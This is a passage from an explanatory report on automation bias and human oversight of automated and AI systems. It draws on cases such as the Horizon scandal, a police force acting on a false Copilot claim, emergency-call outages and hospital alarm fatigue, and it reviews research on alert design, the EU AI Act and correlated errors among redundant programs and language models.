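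In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more by law in 2024.

The prosecutors made a commission error by acting on the system's output instead of properly investigating other evidence. English law made this easier because, for most of the period, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A sub-postmaster could dispute the figure but had little chance of proving it wrong without access to Fujitsu's records.

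Each court also considered one case at a time. A single defendant who blames the computer may well be lying, but hundreds who independently blame the same computer are much better evidence of a fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu could see all the complaints together, but a sub-postmaster could not and so would not know how many others there were.

Automation bias is still an incomplete explanation. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first part of its final report in 2025. It found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes, while the organisation kept claiming that its data was always accurate. Better training or a clearer screen may correct someone's belief in a wrong figure, but knowingly presenting an unreliable figure in court is a different problem, which none of the experiments described earlier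 studied.

In the only case that involved AI, West Midlands Police used a false result from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The force had recommended banning supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Its intelligence material mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, which never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted to MPs in January 2026 that the claim came from Copilot. He had denied to Parliament for weeks that the force had used AI.

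Anyone could have checked the claim against a list of West Ham's fixtures. It is unclear whether any officer saw evidence that contradicted it, so officers may have failed to check the claim rather than dismissed evidence against it. Either would be automation bias if the reason was trust in the tool. Guildford's denials also suggest that the force had no reliable record of where the claim came from, and anyone who did not know it came from a chatbot would have had less reason to check it.

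Several groups could have caught the mistake. According to the Home Secretary's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026), Birmingham City Council made the decision on the advice of a safety advisory group, which had acted on the police recommendation. If the council relied on the group and the group relied on the police, neither would have caught a police error about the fixture. The officers in San Francisco who stopped Denise Green's car relied on one another in the same way.

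The false match was only part of the case for the ban, and removing it might not have changed the recommendation. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found that the force had not engaged enough with the local Jewish community and paid too little attention to important details, including at senior levels, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026). He also found confirmation bias, according to the headline of Police Professional's *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*.

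Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, would explain the error at least as well as trust in AI. Officers who already wanted a ban might have accepted a false match from a newspaper or a colleague just as readily. This resembles the selective adherence in the teacher experiments. To separate the two explanations, an inquiry can ask the officers whether they would have checked a Copilot result that made the supporters look harmless, but they may not know.

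Cooke's findings may also change. He set them out in HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter from the police inspectorate updating the Home Secretary on a wider inspection.

### What inquiries can establish

Inquiries are good at working out what happened and in what order, and their experiments can settle questions about equipment almost as well after a failure as before it. The NTSB had recordings that showed, to the second, when each instruction reached the second Metro train. Its investigators also bridged the rails to imitate a train on the faulty circuit and the five circuits before it. The system detected the imitation wherever they placed it on the first five. On the faulty circuit, it detected the imitation reliably at one end, intermittently at the other and not at all in the middle.

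The records of what people knew are usually less exact. The FCC gives several times, from 12:58 to about 2:00 a.m., for when CenturyLink told Intrado about the failed calls. Depending on which is correct, Intrado had a clear warning from another company for between four and five hours. Even simple totals can be unreliable. The account that TelSoc republished reports 605 failed emergency calls in one place and 605 attempted calls, of which 150 connected, in another. The second version fits the regulator's figure of more than 450 failures.

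Inquiries can also establish who was responsible for what. They can find, for example, that a transit authority devised a test but never taught it to its technicians, or that an administrator left an alarm at its default grade. Managers can use these details to decide where to look for problems, but the details seldom appear in override rates or surveys. Experiments can show that people respond less to unreliable alarms, but they cannot uncover specific lapses like these.

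How far an inquiry assigns blame depends partly on its purpose. American law prevents anyone from using an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so NTSB investigators can say that the controllers were not at fault, or that a manager was, without deciding who pays. Schott reviewed Optus for the company's own board. That does not make her findings wrong, and they were very critical of Optus, but a regulator that must prove 1,005 breaches in court will ask different questions.

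Claims about what would have prevented a failure vary in strength. The FCC judged that Intrado's later changes, such as automatically sending a failed call to the other hub, would most likely have prevented the outage had they been in place. This is convincing because it depends mainly on how the equipment works. It is harder to know whether Intrado's staff would have found the fault within minutes if the alarms had carried a higher grade, because the outage in Oregon could still have misled them.

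### How hindsight distorts the findings

Anyone reading an inquiry's report already knows that the service failed. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that being told the outcome of a historical episode made people judge that outcome to have been more likely, and that they were largely unaware of this effect. An investigator who knows that calls were failing may similarly find it hard to imagine how an engineer could have seen an alert and considered it unimportant.

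*Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the software-failure blog *Surfing Complexity*, disputes the Schott review's conclusion that only a lack of care and discipline could explain the mistakes. Someone classified the upgrade as having no impact, and three reviewers approved the instructions. These decisions presumably made sense to them at the time, and the post criticises Schott for showing little interest in why. If the screens made a rising failure rate hard to see, for example, telling staff to take more care would not help the next person see it.

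The blog also points out that the engineer who did the work followed the approved instructions, and that the original decision to isolate the firewall was meant to reduce risk. It goes too far in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved failing to follow a process. Some engineers missed meetings where they should have assessed the upgrade, and Nokia used old instructions when it had newer ones. But the main criticism is fair. Carelessness is a poor explanation when so many people at two companies made related mistakes.

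The staff's response to the alerts is the hardest part to judge. Schott was astounded that staff could overlook alerts because they seemed related to work in progress, when that work might itself have caused a problem. The blog replies that signals during an upgrade are often ambiguous. Both could be right. Engineers who disconnect equipment expect some alerts, and if nearly all of these are harmless, it is natural to assume the next one will be too.

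A fairer test is whether checking was worthwhile given what the engineers could have known. If only one in every hundred alerts during upgrades signals a real fault, and each alert takes five minutes to check, finding one fault would take about eight hours of work. That is very little time if the fault might block emergency calls, so by this standard somebody should have investigated, whatever happened later.

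But the engineers would also have needed to choose the right check. An ordinary test call would have connected, because ordinary calls were taking another route, and an engineer could have concluded that the network was working. Only a test call to the emergency number, or a regional count of emergency calls, would have revealed the fault. Under Australian rules, phone companies must limit emergency calls that are not genuine, which may make staff reluctant to test the number.

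Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by asking what else was on the screen at the time and how staff had treated similar alerts before. When the NTSB considered whether the Metro's controllers could have prevented the crash by acting on the alarms from the faulty circuit, it also counted the thousands of other alarms they received and examined how the software handled them. If it had reported only the alarms from that circuit, the controllers would have looked negligent. The FCC was similarly careful when it wrote that the low grade of Intrado's alarms did not reflect their potential severity "in hindsight".

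### The ignored alarms that did no harm

Even an inquiry free of hindsight would have a selection problem, because nobody holds inquiries into days when nothing went wrong. At 8,000 a week, the Metro's track-circuit alarms would come to about 416,000 a year. Staff and software ignored nearly all of them, almost always without consequence, but an inquiry starts from the few that came before a disaster.

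Investigators need to count how often staff ignore alerts on days when nothing goes wrong to judge whether ignoring them is dangerous. Suppose investigators look at 20 disasters and find that staff had ignored an alert before 18 of them. If staff also ignore an alert on 90 per cent of ordinary days, ignored alerts are no more common before disasters than at any other time. If staff do so on only 30 per cent of ordinary days, ignored alerts are three times as common before disasters, and managers have good reason to worry. More inquiries into disasters alone would not show which is the case.

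When the NTSB examined old data from the Rosslyn circuit, it found the same kind of fault as far back as 1988, the earliest year with records. The circuit had therefore had the problem for at least 17 years before the two near-collisions of 2005. To anyone who ignored it in 1990, the fault would have seemed harmless for many years.

Those years are a poor measure of the danger. Trains were at risk only if one stopped within the faulty stretch while another followed, which depended on traffic, speed and chance. If such a fault caused a fatal crash once every 20 years on average, an organisation that ignored it would probably go a decade without one. This is also why near-misses are so valuable. The trains near Rosslyn gave the transit authority most of the information a crash would have, four years early and without any deaths.

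The selection problem applies to back-ups too. A second hub that takes over within seconds does not lead to a long report, so these cases cannot show how often duplicate systems fail. NATS's back-up may have protected the service from many ordinary faults before it received a flight plan that neither copy could process. Inquiries can show that a kind of failure is possible and explain how it happened. To find out how common it is, a service would have to keep its own records, including the alerts that staff ignored without consequence and the times when the back-up worked.

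## Tests of ways to improve alerts and human checks

When staff ignore alerts, a service can send fewer of them or give staff more information about each one. Sending fewer always risks leaving a real event unanswered. The extra information doesn't reduce the number of alerts, but staff may use it to decide which ones to skip.

### Removing alarms at Boston Medical Center

Heart monitors on a cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center used to sound 87,823 alarms a week, about one every seven seconds. After changes, the number fell to 9,967, about one a minute, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*.

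ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* explains how the hospital did it. Many of the alarms were low-level warnings that stopped by themselves when the reading returned to normal. Nurses often waited for this to happen, so the cause remained and the alarm soon sounded again. The hospital decided that every audible alarm should require immediate action, and made four changes:

1. Some warnings became silent messages on the screen.
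2. Heart-rate warnings became "crisis" alarms. A nurse had to respond every time, either by helping the patient or by adjusting the alarm limits to suit that patient. A second nurse had to approve any adjustment.
3. The default limits became wider. The low heart-rate limit went from 50 to 45 beats a minute, and the high limit from 120 to 130.
4. Nurses replaced the electrodes on each patient's skin every 24 hours to reduce false readings.

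Making some alarms more urgent can reduce the total number of alarms, because a nurse who has to answer an alarm every time has a good reason to fix whatever keeps setting it off.

The hospital needed no new equipment, but it had to extract and analyse its alarm records, train expert users and spend nurses' time on electrodes. A patient whose heart rate stayed at 125 beats a minute would no longer set off the high-rate alarm. ECRI reports no negative effect on patient safety, but this is weak reassurance because the trial lasted six weeks on one unit, and harm from a missed alarm might take much longer to appear.

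The 89 per cent reduction also counts only audible alarms, so it includes those that the hospital merely silenced. A better measure would be how often staff responded to the remaining alarms. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's director of clinical engineering says that staff responded more, but gives no figures. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* reports a small experiment that did measure responses. Fifteen people worked with default alarm limits and 15 with limits fitted to the patient's condition, and the second group had the higher response rate.

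Other hospitals may not get Boston's results by changing the settings alone. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, concluded that new defaults and standard training were not enough to address alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit. Leaving the limits to individual nurses may not work either. In *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, staff adjusted the limits for only 51 per cent of 337 patients whose heart-rate alarms had sounded, after a median of 17.9 hours. The median change to the upper limit was only five beats a minute, and the adjustments did not reduce the number of alarms. Boston's results may differ because its nurses had to deal with the cause as soon as an alarm sounded, but intensive-care patients are also more seriously ill.

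Herdt and colleagues note that letting operators adjust alarm limits sometimes leads to more missed events. They instead tested using an eye tracker to mute alarms that the operator probably expected. The 24 students in the experiment preferred this to ordinary alarms, but it did not significantly improve their performance. It could also mute an alarm for someone who had looked at a reading without taking it in.

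### What a higher threshold misses

*Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* shows what a service gives up by raising a threshold. It tested software that uses a wearable sensor to detect when someone is getting out of bed:

| Alarm threshold | Bed exits detected | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| 0.35 | 92.9% | 2.9 |
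| 0.50 | 89.9% | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 87.0% | 0.7 |

Raising the threshold from the lowest setting to the highest removes more than four-fifths of the false alarms, but more than doubles the share of bed exits missed, from 5.9 to 13 per cent. Going from 0.50 to 0.70 removes 1.5 false alarms an hour, more than twice as many as the 0.7 removed by going from 0.35 to 0.50, yet each step misses about another 3 per cent of bed exits. A manager who sees only the supplier's chosen setting cannot make this comparison. The figures come from public recordings, so a ward would need to measure its own.

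A limit on the total number of alerts can also remove one kind entirely. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alerts for nine symptoms that might get worse after treatment. When each symptom could trigger an alert before 10 per cent of treatments, 35.7 per cent of treatments had at least one alert. One way to reduce that total to 10 per cent was to set the same threshold for every symptom, a predicted risk of 41 per cent. The system then gave no alerts for nausea or anxiety, because their predicted risk never reached the threshold. A nurse who did not know this might take the absence of a nausea alert to mean that a patient was unlikely to feel sick.

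### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely the event is. The invented monitoring centre could combine its original threshold with the much stricter one considered earlier:

| | Alerts | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: above the strict threshold | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Amber: above the original threshold only | 184 | 4 | 2% |

Graded alarms show staff which alerts to answer first, but they don't make the software more accurate. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while people also worked on another task. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, complied with more alarms and did better on both tasks. Giving people a way to check alarms improved their decisions with either system, but it worsened performance on the other task only for those with ordinary alarms.

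Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested alarms with three and four stages in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. The benefit over binary alarms came from people responding to fewer false alarms, and the number of missed events did not differ. This is encouraging because staff could stop answering lower-grade alerts. If the monitoring centre's staff ignored every amber alert, they would miss four falls a night that the software had detected.

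Grading alerts by likelihood is useful only if the software estimates likelihood accurately. The bed-exit software's estimates were close to correct overall, but nearly all were near zero or one. A middle grade would therefore have contained few cases, making its accuracy hard to check.

### Telling staff the false-alert rate

Telling staff how often a system is wrong costs almost nothing. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of doing so with 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained a mine. An automated system marked possible mines and was right about 83 per cent of the images at each of two settings. One setting gave false alarms on 12 per cent of the images without mines. The other gave false alarms on 24 per cent but missed fewer mines.

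The experimenters told half of the participants about the false-alarm rate. They trusted the system more than the others did, and were about equally ready to report a mine at either setting. The uninformed participants became readier to report a mine when the system gave more false alarms, which is the reverse of a cry-wolf effect. Knowing the rate did not help people tell mines from other objects. The system did not help either: after some practice, participants were right about 84 per cent of images without it and 81 to 82 per cent with it.

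A service also needs to tell staff what share of alerts are true, preferably for each room. In this experiment, 24 per cent of mine-free images produced false alarms, and 21 per cent of alerts were false. These figures are close only because half of the images contained a mine. The monitoring centre's software gives a false alert in 1 per cent of the hours without a fall, yet 92 per cent of its alerts are false. Staff who heard that the false-alert rate was 1 per cent would probably believe nearly every alert.

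### A second source before sending a fire engine

Until October 2024, London Fire Brigade sent crews to automatic fire alarms in all kinds of buildings, day and night. The report behind its decision to change this, *Unwanted Fire Call Signals (AFA)* (Pugsley and Powell, 2024), found that 98 per cent of the calls brigade operators recognised as automatic alarms were false. Only about 0.5 per cent were fires that a crew had to put out.

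Under the new policy, described in London Fire Brigade's *Keeping Communities Safe* (2024), crews no longer go to an automatic alarm in most non-residential buildings between 7 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. unless a person also reports a fire. Homes, hospitals, care homes, schools and listed buildings are among the exceptions. A person is a useful second source because people rarely mistake the dust or steam that can set off a detector for flames. London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* (2024) says that crews will also go if a switch confirms that water is flowing through a sprinkler, but that several detectors sounding together do not necessarily mean a fire.

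The main risk of the new policy is a fire in an empty building. Pugsley and Powell looked at five years of automatic alarms in commercial premises, focusing on weekends, early mornings and early evenings, when there might be nobody inside to confirm a fire. They counted fires that somebody had to put out and that only one call had reported, because a second call would probably have brought a crew anyway. Their tables show 77 of these fires, or about 15 a year. Some of the single calls may have come from people, and the policy would have made no difference to those.

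The report understates the risk by dividing the fires in each period by calls from the whole week. For weekends, it divides 51 fires by 86,405 calls to get 0.06 per cent. If a quarter of those calls came at weekends, the risk for a weekend call would be about 0.24 per cent, or one in 420. That is still low, and sending crews also carries risks. The brigade's vehicles had 127 collisions on the way to automatic alarms in 19 months, or about 80 a year, although some of those journeys were to homes and other buildings that crews still visit.

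Matt Wrack, then general secretary of the Fire Brigades Union, argued in Barnet Post's *Record number of fire related false alarms in London last year* (2024) that alarms exist partly to protect unoccupied buildings, and that fires are not always obvious. Pugsley and Powell think a threat to life is very unlikely in an empty building. Their view addresses the concern about deaths better than the concern about property, because an unreported fire can destroy a business.

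The policy also shifts checking from firefighters to the people in the building. The brigade says nobody should put themselves in danger to investigate, but a shop assistant is less able than a firefighter to judge where the danger is. In its equality assessment, the brigade warned that some black and minority ethnic business groups may be less likely to contact public services, so waiting for a call could leave them less protected. It planned translated guidance and visits to reduce this risk.

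The early results are smaller than the forecasts. Pugsley and Powell forecast about 10,000 fewer call-outs a year in one part of their report and 18,900 in another. London Fire Brigade attended around 52,000 false automatic alarms in the year to March 2024, and its *Automatic fire alarms* gives 47,500 automatic-alarm calls for 2025. Alarms in exempt buildings may have become more common over the same period, which would hide part of the policy's effect.

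Scotland made a similar change in July 2023. Its crews had been going to about 28,000 false alarms a year, and the Scottish Fire and Rescue Service's *Fire crews see reduction of 52 false alarm call outs every day* implies a cut of about two-thirds. Neither service's figures include fires that crews reached late because nobody had confirmed them, so the fall in call-outs shows how much time the policy saves but not how much harm it causes.

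### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Staff can record their own answer before the system shows its recommendation. This gives them a reason to look at the evidence, and lets managers see when someone abandons a right answer for a wrong one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff might look for ways around them.

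Recording an answer before seeing a system's advice can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also asked colleagues for second opinions less often when they disagreed with it, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

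This remedy therefore makes most sense where accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. It suits benefit claims better than emergency calls, where a dispatcher may not have time to write anything down before acting. It would also fail if busy caseworkers learnt to enter a quick guess just to see the score.

### Practice with failures and personal accountability

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check a system more after experiencing its mistakes. The 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training later checked more of the information behind its diagnoses, but the extra checking did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

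Warning people about automation bias seems to achieve less. In an experiment with students, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that training about the bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong instruction) but not omission errors (missing a problem the system did not flag). This is plausible, because only a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier and colleagues, 2001) found no benefit for professional pilots from training about the bias or from display prompts to verify automated information.

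Practice takes staff away from their work, and its effects may fade. Staging failures in a simulator is probably better than staging them in live work, because Bainbridge warned that extra failures would make people distrust the system. A fall-detection exercise should include silent failures as well as false alerts, since a worker who practises only with false alerts may learn to distrust alerts but still trust the system when it indicates that all is well.

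The evidence that holding people accountable reduces their errors is mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier study of professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no effect, but that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps imposing accountability had no effect because the pilots' job already made them accountable. The pilots who felt accountable may have been more careful for other reasons.

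If an agency investigates officials only when they overrule a score and harm follows, officials can protect themselves by accepting every score. Reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those where officials accepted the score, would remove that incentive. The reviews would take reviewers' time, and it would be unfair to blame officials who lacked the time or information to check a score.

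### Planted test cases

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real bomb, so they get little practice at spotting one and their managers have little evidence of how well they would do it. Many airports use software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. After the screener reports the weapon or clears the bag, the software shows that it was a test or what the screener missed.

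The images may also help by making threats less rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep looking carefully when targets became rare again. This practice can also increase false alarms, because people become more willing to say that they have seen something.

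This is good evidence that planted cases could work, but it comes from searches done without an AI system. A public service could adapt the idea by adding files with deliberately wrong recommendations. To test for omission errors, it would also need cases that the system should have flagged but did not. The software must cancel each test before an ambulance leaves or a claimant loses money. The tests must also look like real cases, or staff may learn to spot the tests instead of the errors.

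Managers should also be careful about judging individuals by a few tests. If an official misses four of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 44 per cent. Results for a whole team would give a useful estimate much sooner.

### Adding a second checker

Mosier and colleagues' 2001 experiment also compared pilots flying alone with two-person crews. Automation bias persisted even with a second pilot. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues had similarly found that pairs of students were as likely as individual students to miss unannounced events and follow wrong instructions.

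In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system checked it less than people who did the job alone, which could explain why pairs had no clear advantage. For example, suppose a person working alone checks 80 per cent of a system's outputs. If two people each check a random 50 per cent, together they will cover only about 75 per cent. Each would have to check more than about 55 per cent for the pair to cover more than the person working alone.

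Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing. People may work less hard when nobody can identify their contribution, or because they trust their partner to notice a problem. Doing less may even be rational. If a colleague will catch 90 per cent of errors, a second person's check is worth only about a tenth as much as it would be alone. But if both people reason this way, neither does the check that the other is counting on.

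A second check is more likely to help if neither person can see the other's answer and managers record each person's misses separately. The two could also use different evidence, with one looking at the picture and the other phoning the home. A second check takes more staff time, so a service should test whether giving that extra time to one person would catch more errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

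Some of these ideas now appear in law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who can get public benefits and setting priorities for emergency calls. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
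- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop it safely

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because Cymek's results suggest that two people who count on each other may check less. The law allows exceptions to the two-person rule in policing, migration and border control.

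The duty to keep people aware of automation bias has weaker support, since training about the bias had no effect on Mosier's pilots. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a supplier that puts a warning in the manual still cannot give a caseworker more than ten minutes per file. Regulators and courts could still interpret the requirement for effective oversight as demanding more than a warning.

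The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July delayed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, including benefits and emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover.

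### Whether oversight rules make faulty tools acceptable

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. They let governments use tools that would be too risky without a person checking them. If people cannot check them reliably, the tools stay in use with little protection. The policies also let the agency and the supplier blame the official who accepted a bad recommendation, even if the real mistake was buying the tool.

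Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would get to review that justification before the agency could adopt the tool. This test is stricter than asking whether an official is allowed to overrule a score.

Defenders of human oversight can argue that it fails under bad conditions but may work under better ones. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had some of these advantages, and they caught many scores that were wrongly low but were less successful with those that were too high.

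This reply is persuasive for tasks in which staff can find independent evidence of a mistake. It is much less persuasive for predictions such as a child's risk of harm, where staff may have no such evidence. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because Green would accept oversight if evidence supported it. They still disagree about who must provide that evidence and whether an agency may use the tool while it waits for the results.

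An agency could partly test whether its human checks work by planting wrong recommendations in a trial and deciding beforehand how many its staff must catch. If they caught too few, it would have to improve the checks or abandon the tool. Paying for good checks may be harder than testing them. If deciding a case from scratch takes 25 minutes and properly reviewing the tool's recommendation takes 20, the tool saves only five minutes. A manager who bought it to save more will be tempted to shorten the review.

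## How organisations can avoid depending on one AI component

Better alerts and careful staff are little help if a service cannot work without its AI tool. To avoid this dependence, managers need to know which steps rely on the tool and what would replace it.

In a hypothetical ambulance control room that takes 1,000 calls a day, software transcribes each call while the caller is speaking. An AI model reads the transcript and rates the call red (send an ambulance now) or green (a nurse will ring back within two hours). The call-taker can change the rating but rarely does.

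### Tracing one call

Managers can look for single points of failure by following one case through the service. At each step they ask what would happen if the component stopped, and what would happen if it were wrong. Here, a man rings because his wife has collapsed:

| Step | If it stops | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The phone network carries the call. | He hears a busy signal, and the control room sees only a quiet night. | The call goes to another region's control room. |
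| Software transcribes the call. | The model has nothing to rate. | "Not breathing" becomes "now breathing". |
| The model rates the call. | The call-taker must decide alone, which she has not done for a year. | The call goes green and no ambulance leaves. |
| The call-taker confirms the rating. | Callers wait in a queue. | She accepts a green rating for a dying woman. |
| A nurse rings back. | Nobody speaks to him again. | The nurse has read the transcript and expects a minor problem. |

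One misheard word could mislead both the model and the nurse, because they read the same transcript. The call-taker heard the man directly, so she is the only independent check before the nurse rings him.

A trace should also cover what each component relies on, such as a login service or a data centre. A list of suppliers won't reveal this, as AT&T found on 8 March 2017. According to the FCC's *March 8th, 2017 AT&T VoLTE 911 Outage Report and Recommendations* (2017), the phone company used two contractors, Comtech and West, to work out which call centre should receive each emergency call on its 4G voice network. AT&T accidentally removed Comtech's addresses from a list of trusted senders, so its equipment rejected Comtech's replies. The errors made the equipment repeatedly reset its links. West's replies used the same links, so each reset cut off West too.

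About 12,600 people could not reach 911 in the normal way during the five-hour outage, although neither contractor's network had failed. AT&T has since given each contractor a separate path.

The trace should also record who can change each component and what tests they must run first. AT&T had stricter rules for changing "infrastructure" than for changing "customer" equipment. Its records labelled the connections to its contractors as customer equipment, so staff could change them at a busy time without extensive testing.

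### How much a back-up helps

A system that is unavailable 1 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If a service has two such systems and they fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, or about 53 minutes.

The benefit is much smaller if some failures share a cause. Let u be the share of time that each system is unavailable, and c the share of that time due to causes that stop both. Then:

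- share of time both are down = cu + ((1 − c)u)²

| Share of each system's downtime with a common cause | Time both are down in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 10% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours |

If 10 per cent of each system's downtime comes from shared causes, those causes account for nearly all of the downtime that remains with a back-up in place. Adding a third system with the same shared causes would cut downtime by only about 43 minutes a year, while halving the shared downtime would cut it by more than four hours. Moving the back-up to a different network may therefore be a better use of money than buying another back-up.

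These figures assume that the service switches to the back-up immediately. They also cover only systems that stop working. If one model rates a call red and another rates it green, staff cannot tell from the disagreement which is right. The service could use the majority rating from three models, but that helps only if the models make different mistakes.

### Programs that fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random tests.

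Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. Their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently.

Some programmers made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were hard for everybody. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can make an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes, so separating the teams did not prevent them.

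Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs, and said that using several versions could still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for a service that needs extreme reliability, tests cannot show that two programs fail independently. If each program fails once in a million cases, independence implies that they fail together once in a trillion, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

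*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. In 429 of the million tests, at least two programs failed on the same test. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such tests would have been expected. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times.

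Voting removed about two-thirds of the failures, but if the failures had been independent, the same error rates would have left an average of less than one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortfall across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among programs from one model achieved less than 30 per cent.

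### Language models that share mistakes

A public service is more likely to use a second AI model to check the first one's judgement than to have several models write the same program. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

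After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on one set of questions, and about 7 points more often on another. Adding a second supplier may therefore protect a service well against outages but do little to prevent errors.

More accurate models were also more likely to share their mistakes. They can still be better back-ups, because they make fewer mistakes. For example, if two models are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and half of those cases overlap, both are wrong in 5 per cent of cases. If two better models are each wrong in 2 per cent of cases and 80 per cent of those overlap, both are wrong in 1.6 per cent.

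A standard formula shows how much independent evidence a group of models provides:

- independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, ten models are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only five. Measurements give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5, and together they did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

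A majority vote among several models can give worse answers than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

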